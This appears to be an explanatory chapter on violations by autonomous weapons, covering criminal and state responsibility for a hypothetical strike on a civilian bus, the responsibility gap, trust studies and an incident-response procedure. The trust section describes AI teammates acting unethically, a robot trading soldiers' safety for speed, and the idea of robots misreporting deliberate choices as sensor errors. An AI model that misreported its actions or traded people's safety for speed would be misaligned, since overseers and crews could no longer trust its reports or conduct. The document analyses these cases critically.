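The grade of a violation depends on the rule broken, which can be a poor guide to the harm done. A missing message is a minor fault, but it can lead to serious harm if the mission commander, unaware of the escort's plan, sends another aircraft into the missile's path. Civilian deaths do not always mean that someone broke the law of war, since that law tolerates some incidental harm and some honest mistakes. A machine can also follow all its rules and kill the wrong people, as the Patriot crew's self-defence rules allowed in 2003. When that happens, the rules need correcting.

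A unit will rarely know the right grade for a violation in the first hour. It is safer to respond to the most serious violation the evidence allows and downgrade it later, because nobody can recover an erased recording.

### Why the military treats breaches as grave

Most workplaces can undo a mistake, as when a bank reverses a payment, but a military cannot undo a missile strike. Soldiers can therefore face punishment for disobeying an order even when no harm results.

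Soldiers also risk their lives based on what they expect their comrades to do. A platoon crossing a road at night may know only that the robot on its left will not fire to the right of a certain tree. If the robot fires past that tree once, even without hitting anyone, the soldiers have to watch it as well as the enemy.

An unauthorised shot can also widen a conflict. If a drone strikes a radar just across a border, the government on the other side cannot tell a software fault from a deliberate attack. It may retaliate before anyone has read the drone's log. This is one reason governments issue rules of engagement much narrower than the law.

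A commander can remove a reckless pilot from a squadron, but grounding one autonomous escort achieves little if nine others run the same program. Copies are also poor at checking one another, because if one misidentifies an unusual airliner as a bomber, the escort beside it probably will too.

Zampaglione and colleagues warn that the parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody programmed, so the fault may not lie in any single component. In software that manages a whole battle, such interactions could corrupt the system's goals and lead to inaccurate targeting. Replacing the part that seems to have failed might then leave the cause in place.

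### Who answers for a strike on a bus

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) includes a case that shows how hard it can be to assign criminal responsibility. An autonomous weapon system programmed to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who could have suspended the attack does not. Suppose the passengers die, and a commander had activated the weapon after it passed its tests and legal review.

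The weapon cannot stand trial. *General Principles of Criminal Law*, the third part of the Rome Statute, gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction only over "natural persons". That leaves the operator, the commander, the developer and the state to answer for a violation.

To convict an operator under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove "intent and knowledge" (Article 30), unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) Attacking civilians*, the prosecutor in a case about that war crime must also show that the accused directed an attack and intended civilians to be its object. In the Katanga case, which concerned the equivalent crime in civil wars, the judges required civilians to be the primary object of the attack.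 That crime does not cover incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a military target, according to the passage that Case Matrix Network quotes.

Other courts have used a wider standard. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that war crimes generally require a "wilful" act, which usually means an intentional or reckless one. A reckless person is not certain of the result but accepts that it may happen. Ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime, though it can justify disciplinary action. Article 30 does not mention recklessness, and being aware that a consequence will occur is more than accepting that it may. The operator's position may therefore depend on which court hears the case:

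| What the operator believed | Under Article 30 | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The target was a tank | No crime, because the mistake removes the intent | No crime, but perhaps discipline for carelessness |
| It might be a bus, and the operator let the attack continue | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime |
| It was certainly a bus full of civilians, and the operator let the attack continue | Possibly a crime | Possibly a crime, with a stronger case than in the row above |

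Even the last row is uncertain, because the operator did not start the attack on the bus. A court would have to decide whether failing to stop a machine amounts to directing an attack. Opinio Juris treats the criminalisation of such failures as one of three gaps in the law.

Lowering the standard would help less than one might expect. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an argument by the lawyer Marta Bo that even a standard based on accepting a risk would often not be met when people work with machines. Autonomy changes what the operator perceives, so an operator whose screen labels the bus "tank" may never become aware of a risk to accept.

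**The commander.** A commander who orders a crime, or recklessly sends a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets into a city, can be directly responsible. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers failures to control subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to establish that:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime
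- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

"Should have known" is a demanding standard for commanders. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia instead required that a commander had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", so a commander who received no warning was less likely to be held responsible there.

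Crootof argues that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit a machine acting on its own. A machine has no intent, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent. It is also doubtful whether a commander has effective control over something that acts too fast to stop and cannot be punished. Command responsibility would therefore not apply if the weapon hit the bus because of an unforeseen fault. It could still apply through the operator, for instance if the operator knowingly let the attack continue and the commander had ignored earlier signs that the operator would do so.

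Earlier incidents can change a commander's legal position more than the choice of doctrine does. Suppose a report last week showed that the software had mistaken three buses for tanks. A commander who reads it and still sends the weapon to a busy road has accepted a known danger, and a court that treats recklessness as enough for guilt could convict them directly. Reporting near misses therefore protects civilians by warning commanders and by making it harder for them to plead ignorance.

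*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then count as commanders alongside the officers in charge. This would extend criminal responsibility to people whose decisions affect the outcome long before a battle. But Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Calling software a subordinate looks very much like an analogy, so states would probably have to amend the statute before the International Criminal Court could adopt this approach.

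**The developer.** A programmer could be a war criminal for deliberately designing the weapon to attack buses, but not for making an ordinary coding error. Article 25 covers people who provide the means for a crime only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely, which is a much lower standard.

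Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product. The passengers' families would find it harder to bring a civil claim, because they have no contract with the supplier and may have no court that will hear them.

The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states. Crootof says an autonomous weapon's actions are legally attributed to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or a soldier. If those actions break international law, the state owes full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that military AI raises no unique issues in the law of state responsibility, though it complicates the responsibility of individuals.

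The bus strike must still be unlawful for the state to be responsible. If the force took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable, the state may owe nothing. Crootof's second *War Torts* article (2022) points out that, whatever the weapon, nobody is liable for civilian harm that is lawful but unintended, however terrible.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. When a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, its makers and users may lose both, and then nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

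Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they disclosed the weapon's limits and could not control its later choices. Blaming the commander is unfair if the weapon chose its target in a way the commander could not foresee. Blaming the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

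Militaries usually reply that commanders answer for what they deploy. Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the British government's position that "human responsibility and accountability cannot be removed" at any level of autonomy. This is persuasive for the decisions that commanders make themselves, such as where to send the weapon, for how long and after which warnings. Ramos had given the order to fire on his own Rangers, so he could truthfully tell his commander that it was his.

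The policy is less persuasive as a promise that someone will be to blame for every death. If the tests included thousands of buses and the weapon attacked none of them, the commander took a small risk that seemed reasonable. If the tests left out buses, the people who planned them are mostly to blame. Punishing the commander in either case would satisfy the policy but be unfair. Opinio Juris also asks whether such statements imply strict liability for anyone who uses military AI, which the law of armed conflict does not otherwise contain.

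The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that accidents by machines are no different from accidents by soldiers. Soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, and courts do not convict them. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that this comparison is too simple, because errors with autonomous weapons usually come from a chain of human and machine errors. It advocates accountability for the whole system of people and technology.

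Heller's point weakens Sparrow's argument considerably. If every death in a just war needed a culpable person, ordinary bombs with faulty fuses would be unethical too. The reply is more useful for investigators, who should look beyond the last person to touch the controls. But they may find only several small errors, none serious enough to punish.

Scale makes the problem worse than it is with soldiers. A government that fields 500 aircraft with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions can predict that violations will occur, though not which decisions will produce them. By fielding the aircraft, it knowingly accepts some wrongful attacks. No individual commander intended any of them, and civilians were not the object of the attacks, so the crime of attacking civilians still does not fit. But people decided to accept that rate, and it is fair to ask the officials who approved the fleet to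 defend the decision.

Crootof proposes making states pay without proof of fault. Domestic law often applies this rule, called strict liability, to dangerous animals and hazardous activities, which it allows as long as people pay for the damage. Crootof thinks victims of autonomous weapons could almost never prove which designer, tester or officer was careless, and under strict liability they would not have to. A state that had to pay even when it was not at fault would also have a reason to use the weapons less often and protect them from hackers. It could reduce its payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

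Governments have paid before without accepting blame. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed when USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, but never admitted fault. Between 2001 and spring 2007 it paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. Crootof takes such payments as a sign that states might accept a formal duty to pay, provided it did not imply a crime.

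Voluntary payments are weaker evidence than that, because a government can stop them whenever it likes. Sums of this size are also small beside a large military budget, so they may not deter much. And it would be odd to compensate families when software made the mistake but not when a tired pilot did. Crootof's 2022 article avoids this inconsistency by proposing compensation for civilian harm in war more generally. Even with these weaknesses, strict liability would do more for the families on the bus than a trial that ends in acquittal.

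Wood argues that treating people as handlers makes responsibility easier to trace, since each handler has known duties towards a particular machine. Webb and Hunt similarly want a plan, written before the mission, that defines how far each person is morally and legally responsible for the robots. Such duties would help investigators in the bus case ask whether the handler checked the road, knew how the weapon performed near civilian vehicles and had the power to halt the strike. Written duties would also counter what Zampaglione and colleagues call a "moral buffer", in which the machine's involvement makes its users feel less responsible.

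An autonomous weapon may hit a bus even when its handler has performed every duty. If nobody deserves blame, there is a responsibility gap in that sense. But the state can still take responsibility by explaining what happened, compensating the victims' families and preventing it from happening again.

### What a violation does to trust

The people who worked with the machine must decide whether to rely on it again. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulations, often separating acts people consider unethical from ordinary errors.

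*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies. In one, people read scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that followed or broke ethical principles. Violations lowered both their trust in the teammate and their opinion of its ethics, but the kind of violation affected only their opinion. In the other study, people worked on a team task with a simulated AI teammate that acted unethically and then apologised or denied it. In focus groups afterwards, they said that neither response had repaired the damage. They still had some trust in the teammate, though, because they thought it could perform its tasks.

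In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in forty teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate. The teammate acted ethically or unethically in each of three missions, then apologised or issued a denial. Unethical acts lowered trust in the teammate and in the whole team, and again neither response restored it. The teams' scores did not suffer, and the unethical teammates had shorter times. A commander who looked only at results might therefore keep a machine that its crew had good reason to distrust.

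A violation affects more than people's reported trust. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, a researcher played the AI member of a three-person team. The AI's unethical acts affected nearly all the outcomes measured, including how closely people monitored their teammates, how confident they felt and how afraid they were. Closer monitoring may be the right response to a faulty machine, but it takes attention away from the enemy.

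### Errors, choices and apologies

The reason for an incident can affect how far trust recovers, even when the outcome is the same. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military patrols, half with a robot partner and half with a human soldier. On each patrol, the partner led the student through an area with hidden explosives, and one went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. On one patrol, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, knowing the danger, because they were losing time.

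The students rated their partner's ability, its concern for their welfare (benevolence) and its adherence to acceptable principles (integrity) on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
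| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that admitting an error repaired all three kinds of trust, while explaining a choice repaired only trust in the partner's ability. "Repaired" overstates the result for ability, because trust in it stayed well below its starting level after both explanations. That seems sensible, since admitting to a weak sensor doesn't make a partner better at finding explosives. The researchers found no difference between human and robot partners, but with 22 students in each group they could have missed a modest one.

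The fall in benevolence ratings after the second explanation may also be good calibration, because the students had learned that their partner would trade their safety for time. An army that wanted only to keep trust high could program its robots to describe such choices as sensor errors. This would probably work, judging by the students' ratings, but it would give soldiers a false idea of what the robot will do next time.

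How well an apology restores trust depends on the audience. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI partner gave wrong advice and then apologised. Trust recovered significantly only when the apology expressed regret, and more so when it included an explanation. A later experiment confirmed the benefit with civilians but not with a military sample. Some military participants said afterwards that admitting "I was wrong" is acceptable in the Dutch forces, but that hardly anyone says "I am sorry". That may explain the difference, though the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

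Giving people information helped trust more consistently. In Kox's experiments, both civilians and military participants trusted the partner more when it gave its certainty with each warning, such as "danger detected with 80% certainty". Among civilians, this also reduced the loss of trust after an error. Trust fell when a robot departed from the plan without explanation, but regular updates about what it was doing prevented this.

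Other research supports giving explanations after ordinary failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites work in which detailed, specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot apparently refused to cooperate when a user needed help, and people's trust recovered faster and more fully when it explained why. This is useful for machines that must sometimes refuse an order, because a crew can still trust a machine that gives a clear reason for refusing.

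Denials and promises are riskier. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which denying a fault was sometimes worse than doing nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises all lost their effect as violations accumulated, and a broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler responses did. A machine should therefore not promise that a fault will not recur until engineers have tested the repair.

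None of these experiments involved a real death, and most measured opinions rather than whether people would go on another mission with the machine. They still suggest that a scripted apology after a strike on civilians would be nearly useless and probably offensive. The pilots in *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human-AI Teaming* wanted to understand how a machine teammate had reached its decision and to see signs of improvement, though they doubted they could understand its processing. A crew with those doubts needs evidence from people who have examined the machine.

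### From the incident back to service

There seems to be no public military procedure written specifically for violations by autonomous teammates, but existing duties cover parts of one. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires commanders to suppress breaches of the law of war and report them to the competent authorities where necessary. After the strike on the bus, a sound procedure would have six steps:

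1. **Stop.** The operator calls off any further attacks, and the unit gets help to survivors. Headquarters suspends every weapon with the same software, including those in other units. If some of them are protecting troops from missiles, it can keep them running with a person approving each shot, provided there is time for one.

2. **Preserve the records.** Technicians copy the sensor data, software version, settings, messages and orders before anyone restarts or updates the weapon. They also save what the operator's screen displayed, because the operator may have seen much less than the weapon recorded. Someone outside the unit and the supplier keeps a copy. Investigators take statements early, since memory can differ from the recordings, as it did aboard the Vincennes.

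3. **Investigate.** The investigators should have had no part in designing, approving or using the weapon. They replay the attack in a simulator and change one thing at a time, such as the light, the bus's shape or the order. They also examine the target data, training, workload and rules, and then settle the grade of the violation. A safety inquiry can run separately from any criminal one, so that witnesses who fear prosecution will still help to find the fault.

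4. **Correct.** The remedy should match the cause. New software will not fix an order that sent the weapon to a bus route, and disciplining the operator will not fix a classifier. The state compensates the families, prosecutes anyone who committed a crime and warns allies who use the same weapon. If the correction changes how the weapon selects targets, it needs a new legal review.

5. **Retest.** Suppose the replay showed that the weapon mistook a bus for a tank in 20 of 1,000 simulated encounters, or 2 per cent. After the repair, 150 runs without a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 2 per cent, which is hardly evidence of improvement, so the testers need many more. Testers should include vehicles that the engineers did not use while making the repair, and repeat the older tests in case the change has caused a new fault.

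6. **Return to service in stages.** An official who was not responsible for the repair decides whether the weapon may return and under what limits. At first it might only identify targets, then fire with approval for each shot, and regain its former freedom only after a set number of missions. Its crew should prepare as they would for any significant update, and also learn what caused the attack on the bus. Supervisors can then compare how often the crew overrides the weapon with how often it is actually wrong. A crew that overrides nearly every correct decision needs more practice with the repaired version, while one that has stopped checking should not yet be using it near civilians.
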